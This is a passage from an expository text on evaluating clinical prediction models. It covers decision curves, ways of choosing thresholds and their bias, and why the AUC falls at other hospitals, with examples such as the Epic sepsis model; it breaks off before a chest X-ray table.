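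This second way of expressing the gap is useful when acting on everyone is a serious option. In the study of 894 women, ADNEX at a threshold of 10% flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones. Van Calster and colleagues calculate a net benefit of 0.44. The same calculation for advanced surgery on every woman gives 0.43, which is almost as high because nearly half of them had cancer. The difference of 0.014 is equivalent to sparing about 13 in every 100 women unnecessary advanced surgery without missing any cancers.

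A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006. These are four points on the curves for the invented study, with the patients flagged at each threshold in turn:

| Threshold probability | Use the score | Flag everybody | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.172 | 0.158 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.154 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.127 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.089 | −0.333 | 0 |

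The score has the highest net benefit in every row, so a doctor with a threshold between 5% and 40% would do better with it than without it. Its advantage over flagging everybody is small at 5% and would be only 0.003 at 2%, because a threshold that low implies that a false positive does very little harm compared with a missed case, so avoiding one brings little benefit.

A decision curve can't be used to find the best threshold. Net benefit is higher at 5% than at 10% only because false positives count for less at 5%, and the same would be true of almost any score. Clinicians have to agree on a reasonable range of thresholds before they look at the curves within it. *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy*, a study of eye disease in type 2 diabetes, instead took the reasonable range to be the interval in which the model's curve lay above both default policies.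 That interval shows where the model would help, but a threshold inside it might still be unreasonable for the decision at hand.

Getting the score may have drawbacks, for example if it needs an invasive sample. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients a doctor would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect, and subtracting the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit. If the answer for the invented score were 50, the deduction would be 0.02. The score would still have a higher net benefit than flagging everybody at a threshold of 10% (0.134 against 0.111), but a lower one at 5% (0.152 against 0.158).

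They also argue in their guide that statistical significance matters little in choosing between policies. For example, someone who has to take one of two buses home should take the one that is faster on average, even if the difference isn't significant. This is convincing when a hospital has to decide now. If it could test another 300 patients first, a wide confidence interval is a good reason to do so.

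### Rules that ignore the consequences

Most of the common ways to choose a threshold don't explicitly account for harm or benefit, but each one implies an exchange rate between true and false positives. The table illustrates this with the invented study, applying each rule to the same 300 patients and calculating net benefit, assuming one true positive is worth nine false positives.

| Rule | Risk of disease at the threshold | Cases flagged (of 60) | Controls flagged (of 240) | Net benefit |
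|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everybody | none | 60 | 240 | 0.111 |
| Sensitivity of 95% | 6% | 57 | 104 | 0.151 |
| Harm and benefit | 10% | 55 | 78 | 0.154 |
| Youden index | 20% | 49 | 44 | 0.147 |
| Highest F1 | 33% | 42 | 24 | 0.131 |
| Default of 0.5 | 50% | 33 | 11 | 0.107 |
| Room for 30 patients | 66% | 25 | 5 | 0.081 |

Many programs classify a patient as diseased by default if the predicted probability is at least 0.5. With calibrated probabilities, this threshold gives the fewest total errors, so it is the right choice when missing a case is exactly as bad as flagging a control, which is rare in medicine. In the invented study, it misses 27 of the 60 cases. If missing a case is nine times as bad as flagging a control, the 0.5 threshold does worse than flagging everybody.

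The **Youden index** is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and researchers choose the threshold that makes it largest. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, call it by far the most common method in studies of depression screening. It works on any score, calibrated or not, and the result doesn't depend on how many cases the researchers recruited. It is a reasonable way to describe the performance of a score that nobody has yet linked to a particular decision.

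Maximising the Youden index is hard to defend as a rule for treating patients. In the invented study, finding one more case raises sensitivity by 1/60, and flagging one more control lowers specificity by 1/240. The index therefore counts four false positives as equal to one true positive, only because the hospital has four times as many controls as cases. At a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, the ratio would be 19 to 1, although missing a case there is no worse. Van Calster and colleagues object more generally that maximising the index amounts to setting the threshold at the prevalence.

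In the invented study, sensitivity and specificity are both 0.82 at the Youden threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10% finds six more cases but also flags 34 more controls. If missing one case is as bad as nine false positives, those 34 false positives offset about four of the six extra cases, so using the Youden threshold loses the equivalent of about two cases per 300 patients. The loss would be much larger if a missed case were as bad as 50 false positives, and zero if it were as bad as four.

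**A fixed sensitivity.** Doctors often say that a test must find at least 90% or 95% of cancers. This rule is appealing because a missed cancer may be fatal and a minimum is easy to write into a protocol and check. But, as with the partial AUC, the threshold needed to reach it depends on the score and the patients. At the invented hospital, a sensitivity of 95% means flagging patients with a risk as low as 6%, which gives about 15 false positives for each true positive among patients at the threshold. At the clinic with a prevalence of 5%, the same score has to flag patients with a risk as low as 1.4%, and the ratio rises to about 72 to 1, so few people who ask for 95% sensitivity have agreed to the ratios at both sites.

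The threshold can be set where **F1 is highest**. F1 combines PPV and sensitivity into one number, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which is high only if both are high. Like the precision-recall area, it leaves out true negatives, so it suits a search for lesions in a scan better than a decision about patients.

For calibrated probabilities, the threshold that gives the highest F1 is always half of that F1. In the invented study the highest F1 is 0.67, so the threshold is 33%, which accepts up to two false positives for each additional true positive. A model that ranked patients better would have a higher F1 and so a higher threshold, even if the harm and benefit of treatment were the same.

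The threshold that gives the highest F1 also changes with the proportion of cases in the data. *Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations* built models to predict flare-ups in people with mild asthma, using a cohort and a case–control dataset. In the cohort, about 6% of patients had a flare-up, and F1 peaked at a threshold of 0.13. In the case–control dataset, about a fifth had one, and F1 peaked at 0.37. Sampling the patients differently nearly tripled the threshold, although sampling does not affect how harmful a flare-up is.

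A hospital may set the threshold by capacity, flagging as many patients as its staff can see. This is often the most realistic rule, since a flag does no good if nobody follows it up. If the invented hospital has 30 appointments for its 300 patients, giving them to the highest scorers reaches 25 cases, compared with six if they were given out at random. The net benefit in the table is low (0.081) because there are too few appointments, and the hospital cannot use a better threshold until it adds more.

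The threshold should keep the number of patients within capacity, but it should not be lowered just to fill every appointment. With 200 appointments, filling them all would mean acting on patients with a 3% risk, who include about 31 controls for every case. If finding one case justifies at most nine unnecessary appointments, acting on these patients does more harm than good, so some appointments should stay empty.

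Limits also apply day by day. *Beyond predictive metrics* describes a simulation of care for emergency patients who might come back to hospital, in which a provider picks the two highest-risk eligible patients each day. A patient with the same score might be picked on a quiet day and passed over on a busy one. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) gives formulas for the net benefit a score can achieve under such limits. In one example, an intensive care unit has only three free beds. Allowing the hospital to convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovered some of the lost benefit, but with a higher penalty for each false positive, because a converted bed is no longer available for surgery.

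### Choosing and testing on the same patients

The sensitivities in the table come from exact bell curves, but a real team has only its 300 patients. If it uses the same patients to choose a threshold and to measure performance at that threshold, the measured performance will tend to be too high.

In the seven-patient example, the Youden index is highest at a threshold of 0.40, the score of the lowest-scoring case, which gives a sensitivity of 3 out of 3. The best Youden threshold always falls on the score of a case, because lowering it from there can only add false positives until it reaches the next case. The case that sets the threshold is therefore detected by the narrowest possible margin. Among new patients, some similar cases will score 0.38 or 0.39, and the test will miss them.

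In *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*, Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008) simulated studies that chose the threshold from their own data. When the true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, choosing the threshold by the Youden index gave estimates of about 90% for both in studies of 40 patients and about 86% in studies of 200. The shape of the score distribution made little difference to the bias.

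Levis and colleagues checked this with real patients by pooling 100 studies of the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. The studies had 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 had major depression. In the whole group, the best Youden cut-off was a score of 8 or more, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%. They then drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes, chose the best cut-off in each sample, and compared the results with how the cut-off of 8 performed in the whole group.

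| Sample size | Average excess in sensitivity (percentage points) | Range of "best" cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 | 2 to 21 |
| 200 | 4.9 | |
| 500 | 2.2 | |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 5 to 11 |

Specificity was off by less than one point on average. Only a tenth of the participants had depression, so a sample of 100 held about 10 cases and 90 controls, and sensitivity was estimated from far fewer people than specificity. The samples of 500, with about 50 cases each, are the closest match to the invented study. A Youden threshold chosen on that study's 60 cases might overstate sensitivity by about two points. This is less than the ordinary chance error of about five points for 60 cases, but it nearly always makes sensitivity look higher than it is.

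The choice of cut-off is a bigger worry. Only 17% of the samples of 100 people identified 8 as the best cut-off, and even with 1,000 people only 33% did. All the samples came from the same population, so the differences were due to chance. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, with a median of 194 participants and about 20 cases. The best cut-off differed from the standard one in 76% of these studies, and 40% of the studies where it differed recommended their own. Chance is enough to explain such results in studies of that size, although researchers often say that their patients need a different threshold.

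### Keeping the threshold away from the test patients

The simplest remedy is to fix the threshold before looking at the data. When Levis and colleagues used a cut-off of 8 in every sample, the average error in sensitivity was less than one percentage point at every sample size, even with 100 people. Estimates from individual studies still varied, but they were no longer consistently too high or too low. A threshold derived from harm and benefit has the same advantage. The 10% threshold in the invented study comes from a judgment about treatment, so it doesn't depend on the data from the 300 patients.

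If the team must choose a threshold from data, the choice belongs in the inner loop of nested cross-validation, like any other tuning step. The inner loop gives each of the 240 training patients a score from a model fitted without that patient. The team chooses the threshold on those scores and applies it unchanged to the 60 held-out patients. A model fitted to all 240 usually gives overconfident scores for those same patients, so a threshold chosen on its scores would be wrong for new patients.

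A common mistake is to choose the best threshold using all 300 held-out scores from a properly cross-validated model, then calculate sensitivity and specificity on the same scores. These are not fair estimates, because every patient counted in them also helped to choose the threshold. The AUC is still a fair estimate because it doesn't use a threshold.

In *SSR-stacking*, a study of severe short-sightedness among 4,973 schoolchildren, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) correctly chose the threshold before testing it. In each training fold, they selected the threshold with the highest specificity among those with a sensitivity of at least 80%, then applied it unchanged to the held-out classrooms. The median threshold across the five folds was 0.082, far below the default of 0.5, in a group where only 4% of the children had the condition. Sensitivity in the held-out children was 81%, close to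 the training minimum.

With more patients, a team can keep a separate test set. In *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration*, Sherif, Elsayed and Deif (2026) chose their threshold using 3,354 patients with thyroid nodules, then tested it once on 739 others.

A team can account for harm when choosing a threshold from data by stating, for example, that a missed case is nine times as bad as a false positive, and then searching for the threshold with the least total harm. For the 894 women in the ADNEX study, Van Calster and colleagues found that this threshold was 6%, rather than the 10% expected from a well-calibrated model, because the model underestimated their risk of cancer. Searching can therefore compensate for poor calibration, unlike using a fixed 10%. Like any threshold chosen from data, though, the result depends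 on the sample, so the search should be done within the training folds.

Net benefit, like the AUC, can be too high if researchers calculate it on the patients used to fit the model. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, used simulations to compare ways of correcting the curves and found that repeated ten-fold cross-validation worked best. Levis and colleagues also want researchers to report sensitivity and specificity at every possible cut-off, not only at the one that did best. Readers who weigh the harms differently can then look up the results at their own threshold, and other researchers can pool results at a cut-off that was not chosen for its good performance in any of the studies.

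## How much does performance change at another hospital?

The AUC of 0.90 in the invented study applies to patients at the hospital that built the score. When researchers test finished models at other hospitals, the AUC usually falls, on average by a few hundredths. The change varies widely between models. Some lose nearly all their ability to rank patients, and a few do better than they did at the hospital that built them.

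### The average fall

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms tested on external data. About four in five performed worse there than on internal data, and about a quarter of the 86 performed worse by 0.10 or more on a scale with a maximum of 1. The diseases, types of scan and performance measures varied too much to combine the results into one average. The external datasets were typically smaller than the internal ones, so chance explains some of the falls and rises.

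Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, found 572 studies of machine-learned models that predict death, sepsis, kidney failure and similar events in intensive care from routine records. Only 84 tested the model at a hospital that had not supplied development data. In these, the AUC fell by 0.037 on average (95% interval 0.027 to 0.052). It fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. Changes ranged from a fall of 0.391 to a rise of 0.140. The average comes from a statistical model that gives little weight to outliers, so the very large falls barely affect it.

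A fall of 0.037 would take the invented score's AUC from 0.90 to 0.86. Of the 14,400 case-control pairs, the number in which the control scores higher would rise from 1,440 to about 1,970, an increase of more than a third.

Other measures can fall much further than the AUC. Rockenschaub and colleagues describe a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which AUCs dropped only mildly at a new hospital. But on the organisers' measure, which rewarded warnings given at the right time, the models did worse there than making no predictions at all.

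The 0.037 figure also comes from a narrow set of hospitals. Of the 84 studies, 70 used one or both of two public American datasets, MIMIC and eICU, and MIMIC comes from a single hospital. A model built and tested on those two datasets may encounter much larger differences at a hospital in another country.

Smaller reviews report drops in performance that vary widely in size. In *Application of artificial intelligence and psychosocial functioning in psychosis*, all four studies with an external test found a decline. One model's accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points. Another's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for guessing) fell from 78.9% to 59.3%. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Laryngeal Disorders* cites drops of about 10 to 30 percentage points in accuracy and sensitivity when researchers trained a model on one database and tested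 it on another.

### One model in many places

A hospital that is thinking of adopting a score needs to know how much the AUC varies from one place to the next. van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction*, measured this with a registry of cardiovascular models. They used 469 models that had 1,603 external validations between them, and treated each measured AUC as the sum of three parts:

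measured AUC = the model's average AUC + effect of the setting + sampling error

The effect of the setting differs between places with a standard deviation called τ (tau). Across the 469 models, τ averaged about 0.055. The sampling error has the ordinary standard error, s. The range that should contain the true AUC in the next setting 95% of the time, known as a prediction interval, is:

AUC ± 1.96 × √(s² + τ²)

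Suppose a second hospital tests the invented score on 60 cases and 240 controls and finds an AUC of 0.85, with a standard error of 0.032. The confidence interval for that hospital runs from 0.79 to 0.91. With τ at 0.055, the prediction interval for a third hospital runs from 0.73 to 0.97. If the second hospital had tested a million patients, the standard error would be almost zero, but the prediction interval would still run from 0.74 to 0.96. Testing more patients at the same hospital, or testing at more hospitals, cannot narrow the prediction interval to less than about 0.1 on either side of the estimate.

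One good validation result can be misleading, as happened with the CRUSADE score, which estimates the risk of major bleeding after a certain type of heart attack. A year after the score was published, a Spanish study measured an AUC of 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.87). After eight more validations, the pooled AUC of all nine was 0.69 (0.63 to 0.76), and its interval lay entirely below the first one. τ was about 0.09, and the prediction interval for the AUC in the next setting ran from 0.50, which is no better than chance, to 0.89, which most people would call very good.

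Researchers have validated EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of heart surgery, 83 times. Its average AUC is now known precisely, but van Leeuwen and colleagues point out that its AUC at the next hospital is still uncertain.

Few models have been validated that often. Of the 469, 239 had a single external validation, and only 69 had five or more. A single validation gives no information about how performance varies between places, and the usual statistical methods then set τ to zero. Van Leeuwen and colleagues checked the resulting intervals against validations they had left out and found them far too narrow. Using information about τ from the other models in the registry brought the intervals' coverage close to 95%.

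They also borrowed the typical AUC, which was about 0.73. A first result far above that is probably due partly to luck, so the estimate for the next setting should be somewhat closer to 0.73. Applying their figures to CRUSADE's first result of 0.82 gives a best guess of 0.78 for the next setting, with a range of 0.64 to 0.92. The AUC eventually observed was 0.69, which is within that range.

These models were published between 1990 and 2015 and are mostly regression formulas that predict outcomes in heart patients. The performance of a neural network that reads scans may vary more or less between hospitals, so 0.055 may not apply to it, but it is still a better starting assumption than zero.

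Researchers tested about a hundred cardiovascular models on data from randomised trials. The median AUC fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in the trials. The researchers attributed about half of this fall to the trial patients being more similar to one another than the patients used to build the models were.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic health records, released a model that estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals began using it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documentation, based on three sites.

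In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that a sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital admissions. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Later studies found the model weak, but to different degrees. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies with 922,754 admissions and obtained a pooled AUC of 0.65 (0.61 to 0.70). One of the studies covered nine hospitals, where the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Each hospital contributed at least 30,000 admissions, so hardly any of that variation is sampling error. This standard deviation is close to the 0.055 that van Leeuwen and colleagues found for much older models. *Patient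 Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external AUCs for the same model ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

Patel and colleagues made the same comparison for Epic's other tools.

| What the tool predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC in independent studies | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
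| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

The gap in AUC ranges from almost nothing to 0.15 across the five tools, although they all come from one company. Even the deterioration tool, whose average AUC matched Epic's figure, had an AUC of 0.85 at one hospital and 0.63 in a group of 500 patients with COVID-19.

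Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The new version uses a different algorithm, and each customer can adjust it using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems that had tuned and installed version 2. Its AUCs were 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. Version 1, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84.

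This is an improvement, and the developer's figures have held up much better than they did the first time. But each of the four systems used a differently tuned model, so the study doesn't show how version 2 would perform at another hospital without local tuning, or how much of the gain came from the new algorithm rather than the tuning. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues also excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count by then. This removed between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

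The AUC also depended on the prediction task. It was 0.75 to 0.86 for predicting, at each moment, whether sepsis would begin in the next four hours. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1.

### The best model at home may not be the best elsewhere

Developers usually choose between models by comparing their internal AUCs. That choice would still be right at a new hospital if every model lost the same amount. Kutlu and Çolak (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, tested whether the ranking holds on other datasets. They trained nine neural networks to detect heart murmurs in sound recordings from 753 children, using five-fold cross-validation with each child's recordings in the same fold. They then applied the networks,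 without adjustment, to two public collections. The 2016 PhysioNet set has 3,240 recordings, mostly of adults, made with various devices in various places. The 2018 Yaseen set has 1,000 clean recordings from online and textbook sources.

| Network | Internal AUC | PhysioNet AUC | Yaseen AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-BiLSTM | 0.903 | 0.727 | 0.806 |
| Hybrid-KAN | 0.900 | 0.571 | 0.909 |
| Hybrid-MLP | 0.889 | 0.508 | 0.882 |
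| MaxViT | 0.865 | 0.729 | 0.821 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.862 | 0.738 | 0.485 |
| PCG-MambaConformer | 0.862 | 0.601 | 0.985 |
| 1D-CNN | 0.832 | 0.513 | 0.891 |
| 2D-CNN | 0.830 | 0.667 | 0.255 |
| ResNet1D | 0.823 | 0.579 | 0.852 |

On the PhysioNet recordings, every network's AUC fell by at least 0.12, and the average drop was 0.24. Hybrid-MLP went from third place to last, with an AUC no better than chance. The rank correlation between the internal and PhysioNet columns is about 0.04, where 1 would mean the order stayed the same.

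The networks also ranked differently on the two external sets. The rank correlation between the sets is about −0.65, so networks that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. EfficientNet-B0 was the best of the nine on PhysioNet but close to chance on Yaseen. The 2D-CNN had an AUC of 0.255 on Yaseen, so it usually gave healthy hearts the higher scores. Nine networks are too few to estimate the correlations precisely, but a team that had picked its model on either external set would have picked badly for the other.

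Cleaning the training data made the internal AUC a worse guide to performance on other datasets. Annotators could not decide whether 131 of the children's recordings contained a murmur, and Kutlu and Çolak had counted these as abnormal. When Kutlu and Çolak removed these recordings and retrained PCG-MambaConformer, its internal AUC rose from 0.862 to 0.948, but its AUC fell from 0.601 to 0.447 on PhysioNet and from 0.985 to 0.893 on Yaseen.

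PhysioNet was a severe test, and some of the drop in performance comes from a difference in labels, since its "abnormal" recordings include heart diseases that often cause no murmur. But a score for general use will be used on adults, with different microphones and in noisy rooms, and Kutlu and Çolak regard the PhysioNet results as the more realistic of the two.

### Reviews in which external results are just as good

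Several recent reviews report little or no gap between internal and external performance. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* (Bravo-Gonzalez, Dominguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) lists three models for this eye cancer with both an internal and an external AUC. One model's AUC rose from 0.864 at the hospital that built it to 0.931 at the Mayo Clinic. Another's went from 0.849 after bootstrap correction to 0.861 in 240 new patients. The third had an AUC of 0.88 in both tests, although its sensitivity dropped from 100% to 80% in an external set of only 53 images. Each comparison tests the same model on both datasets, so together they are good evidence that AUC does not always fall on external data.

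Many pooled comparisons of internal and external validation don't follow the same models from one to the other. *Prognostic Prediction Models for Ulcerative Colitis* gives a pooled AUC of 0.87 for external validation and 0.83 for internal validation, but only 6 of its 30 studies did both. In *Early warning of postoperative recurrence in trigeminal neuralgia*, the external figure is 0.83, from two studies, and the internal figure is 0.81, from five others. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a review of algorithms that detect macular degeneration in photographs of the retina, reports a sensitivity of 91% in nine studies with external validation and 90% in five without it. These differences could come from better models in one group, easier patients, or chance.

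A gap can also exist without being statistically significant. *Risk prediction models for inadequate bowel preparation before colonoscopy* reports pooled AUCs of 0.76 internally and 0.72 externally and calls them broadly comparable because the difference is not significant (P = 0.144). The 0.04 difference is as large as the average fall in intensive care.

Similar averages may hide wider variation in external results. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pooled models that use scans to predict whether treatment before surgery has destroyed a tumour in the gullet. The pooled AUC was 0.86 in internal validation and 0.84 in external validation. However, the 95% prediction interval for sensitivity in a new study ran from 57% to 89% for internal validation and from 34% to 93% for external validation. The external range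 is too wide to be of much help to a surgeon deciding whether a patient can avoid an operation. The external results may also be too high, because Li and colleagues used the model with the highest AUC whenever a study reported several. When they used the first reported model instead, in the studies that allowed this check, the averages were modestly lower.

A small external set can make the change in a model's performance look larger or smaller than it is. *Machine learning in neuroimaging for predicting H3K27M mutations in diffuse midline gliomas* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of this childhood brain tumour whose external sets had between 13 and 77 patients. The smallest had 6 patients with the mutation and 7 without. By the Hanley-McNeil formula, an AUC of 0.90 in a set that size has a standard error of about 0.10, so a model whose AUC had fallen by 0.10 could easily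 appear unchanged.

### How selection distorts the gap

Published comparisons can exaggerate how much performance falls at another hospital. When a model is picked as the best of 20, luck inflates its AUC, by about 0.03 in the earlier example. That excess would disappear even in new patients at the same hospital, but a comparison with an external test includes it in the loss at the new hospital. In intensive care, 0.03 is most of the average fall.

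Published results can also understate the drop in performance if researchers don't publish disappointing external results. Suppose the true change in AUC across all models follows a bell curve with a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.06. About 20% of models then lose more than 0.10. If researchers publish only half of those bad results and all of the others, the average published change is −0.04, close to the true average, but the share of published models that lose more than 0.10 falls to 11%. Unpublished results therefore distort estimates of how often large drops occur more than they distort the average. Yu and colleagues list publication bias as a limitation of their review, while Rockenschaub and colleagues saw no obvious sign of it in theirs.

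The measured change also depends on which external dataset is used. PCG-MambaConformer's AUC rose from 0.862 to 0.985 on the Yaseen set but fell to 0.601 on PhysioNet, so a paper using either set alone would have missed the other result. Kutlu and Çolak describe the Yaseen set as a comparatively easy benchmark, and their own figures support that. When they trained the model on PhysioNet instead, its AUC was only 0.612 on the children's recordings but 0.942 on Yaseen. Yu and colleagues advise caution about any model that does better on external data, because the cause may be leakage or an unrepresentative set of patients.

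Most models have no external result, so averages of the change in performance leave them out. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026) reviewed 169 studies of AI for kidney disease. Only 21 used external data, and 136 had no clearly identifiable independent test. Rockenschaub and colleagues suspect that untested models would lose more performance at another hospital than tested ones, since a team that plans an external test from the start has a reason to build a model that will pass it.

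## Why does performance change at another hospital?

Suppose a second hospital tests the invented score and finds an AUC of 0.80 instead of 0.90. The team needs to know the cause before it can fix the drop, because collecting data from more patients helps with only some causes. There are six main possible causes.

| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Optimism left over from development | More cases, fewer modelling choices, a stricter internal test |
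| A different case mix | Development patients who resemble the ones the score will be used on |
| A development cohort of clear-cut cases and healthy volunteers | Enrolling everyone in whom doctors suspect the disease |
| Shortcuts, meaning features that mark the hospital, the scanner or the patient's route through care | Cases and controls from every site and every scanner |
| Different equipment or protocols | Several machines in the development data, or a common protocol |
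| A different reference standard | One definition of the disease at both hospitals |

Only the first cause is a form of overfitting, and it would also lower the AUC in new patients at the development hospital. Any of the other five can lower the AUC of a model with no optimism.

### Harder and easier patients

With the bell curves of the running example, the AUC depends only on the gap between the average case and the average control, measured in standard deviations:

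AUC = Φ(gap / √2)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. At the first hospital the gap is 1.81, and Φ(1.28) is 0.90.

Suppose the second hospital is a referral centre. Family doctors have already sent most healthy people home, so the controls there tend to have conditions that look like the disease, which raise their scores by 0.6 standard deviations on average. The gap between the mean scores of cases and controls shrinks to 1.21 standard deviations, and the AUC falls to Φ(0.86) = 0.80. The share of misordered case-control pairs has doubled, although the model is the same and the cases score as high as before. The AUC would fall just as far if the controls were unchanged but the cases were at an earlier stage of the disease and scored 0.6 standard deviations lower.

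The AUC can also rise. Suppose half of the second hospital's controls resemble those at the first, and the other half are healthy people at routine check-ups who score one standard deviation lower on average. The AUC is 0.90 against the first half and 0.98 against the second, so it is 0.94 overall. It rises only because the healthy people are easy to classify, and the score is no better at classifying the patients who were difficult before.

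Van Calster and colleagues explain that a model generally separates patients less well when the patients are more alike, because their estimated risks are also more alike. The type of hospital doesn't reliably predict whether performance will rise or fall. In a study of ovarian tumour models at 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% elsewhere. The models' AUCs were higher at the cancer centres (0.90 to 0.95) than at the others (0.85 to 0.93), although specialist centres might be expected to see patients who are harder to diagnose.

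Case mix rarely explains the whole fall in performance. For the cardiovascular models whose median AUC dropped from 0.76 to 0.64 in trial data, adjusting for differences between the patients raised the median to 0.68. Van Calster and colleagues put this at about a third of the fall, while the original researchers attributed half of the fall to case mix.

### Clear-cut cases and healthy volunteers

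Developers often start with the people who are easiest to find, those with a firm diagnosis and volunteers without symptoms. This leaves out patients whose diagnosis is uncertain, the ones for whom a doctor would want a score. The resulting error is called spectrum bias. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a UCSF course chapter, warns that it is common when researchers sample people with and without the disease separately, because neither group starts out with an unknown diagnosis.

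Researchers have measured the effect with the diagnostic odds ratio, (TP × TN) / (FP × FN), which is 20 for the invented test at its original threshold. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, compared 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses. Diagnostic odds ratios in studies of severe cases and healthy controls were 4.9 times as high as those in studies of ordinary clinical patients. Only five studies used that design, so the 95% interval is wide, from 0.6 to 37. In 1999, Lijmer and colleagues had found diagnostic odds ratios 3.0 times as high in studies that compared a diseased group with a separate control group, with a narrower interval of 2.0 to 4.5.

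If the invented study had recruited its patients this way and the same factor of three applied, the diagnostic odds ratio would be about 7 in ordinary patients, and the AUC would fall from 0.90 to about 0.80.

Separate sampling alone seems to cause less overestimation than choosing extreme patients. In the 37 studies with other case-control designs, Rutjes and colleagues found a ratio of only 1.1, though this interval is also wide (0.4 to 3.4). The test also matters. Two meta-analyses included studies of severe cases and healthy controls. The one on a laboratory test for bacterial infection showed severe overestimation, while the one on a questionnaire on alcohol abuse showed much less.

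Milder forms of selection also inflated the results. Diagnostic odds ratios were 1.5 times as high in studies that did not enrol consecutive patients, and 1.6 times as high in studies that collected their data retrospectively. Studies that enrolled patients referred for the test had diagnostic odds ratios half as high as studies that enrolled patients by their symptoms. Rutjes and colleagues suggest that patients who almost certainly have the disease, or almost certainly don't, are not given the test. If so, a score developed on everyone with a given symptom may do worse in a clinic that tests only patients whose diagnosis is uncertain.

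### Different machines and different labels

Different equipment can change the measurements that go into the score. If the second hospital's machine adds random noise to the invented score, with a standard deviation half as large as the spread between patients, the AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.87. A machine that shifts every patient's score by the same amount leaves the AUC unchanged but makes the threshold wrong. Van Calster and colleagues point out that more precise measurements can also harm performance, because the model's weights were fitted to less precise ones.

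Clinicians also differ in how they record the same information. In one study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals recorded whether each woman was using hormonal therapy. The recorded rate ranged from about 0% to 20% across clinicians. A later survey found that clinicians with high rates had asked more thoroughly, and that clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A model that uses this input therefore receives different information depending on who recorded it.

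A different reference standard changes who counts as a case. Suppose the second hospital's experts label 24 of 240 controls as cases by mistake, and those 24 have typical control scores. The AUC becomes:

(60/84) × 0.90 + (24/84) × 0.50 = 0.79

The score is as good as before, but 24 of the 84 people labelled as cases are healthy, and the score correctly ranks them among the healthy. If the experts had mainly mislabelled high-scoring controls, the fall in measured performance would be smaller. Differences in how patients are diagnosed are common for conditions without a definitive test. A review of 27 studies of models for delirium, an acute state of confusion, found diagnostic methods ranging from structured interviews to reading old charts, and the share of patients labelled delirious varied widely.

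### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the development data without being a sign of the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave the classic demonstration in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and Indiana University. According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. The table gives the AUCs of three networks on X-rays held back from training.

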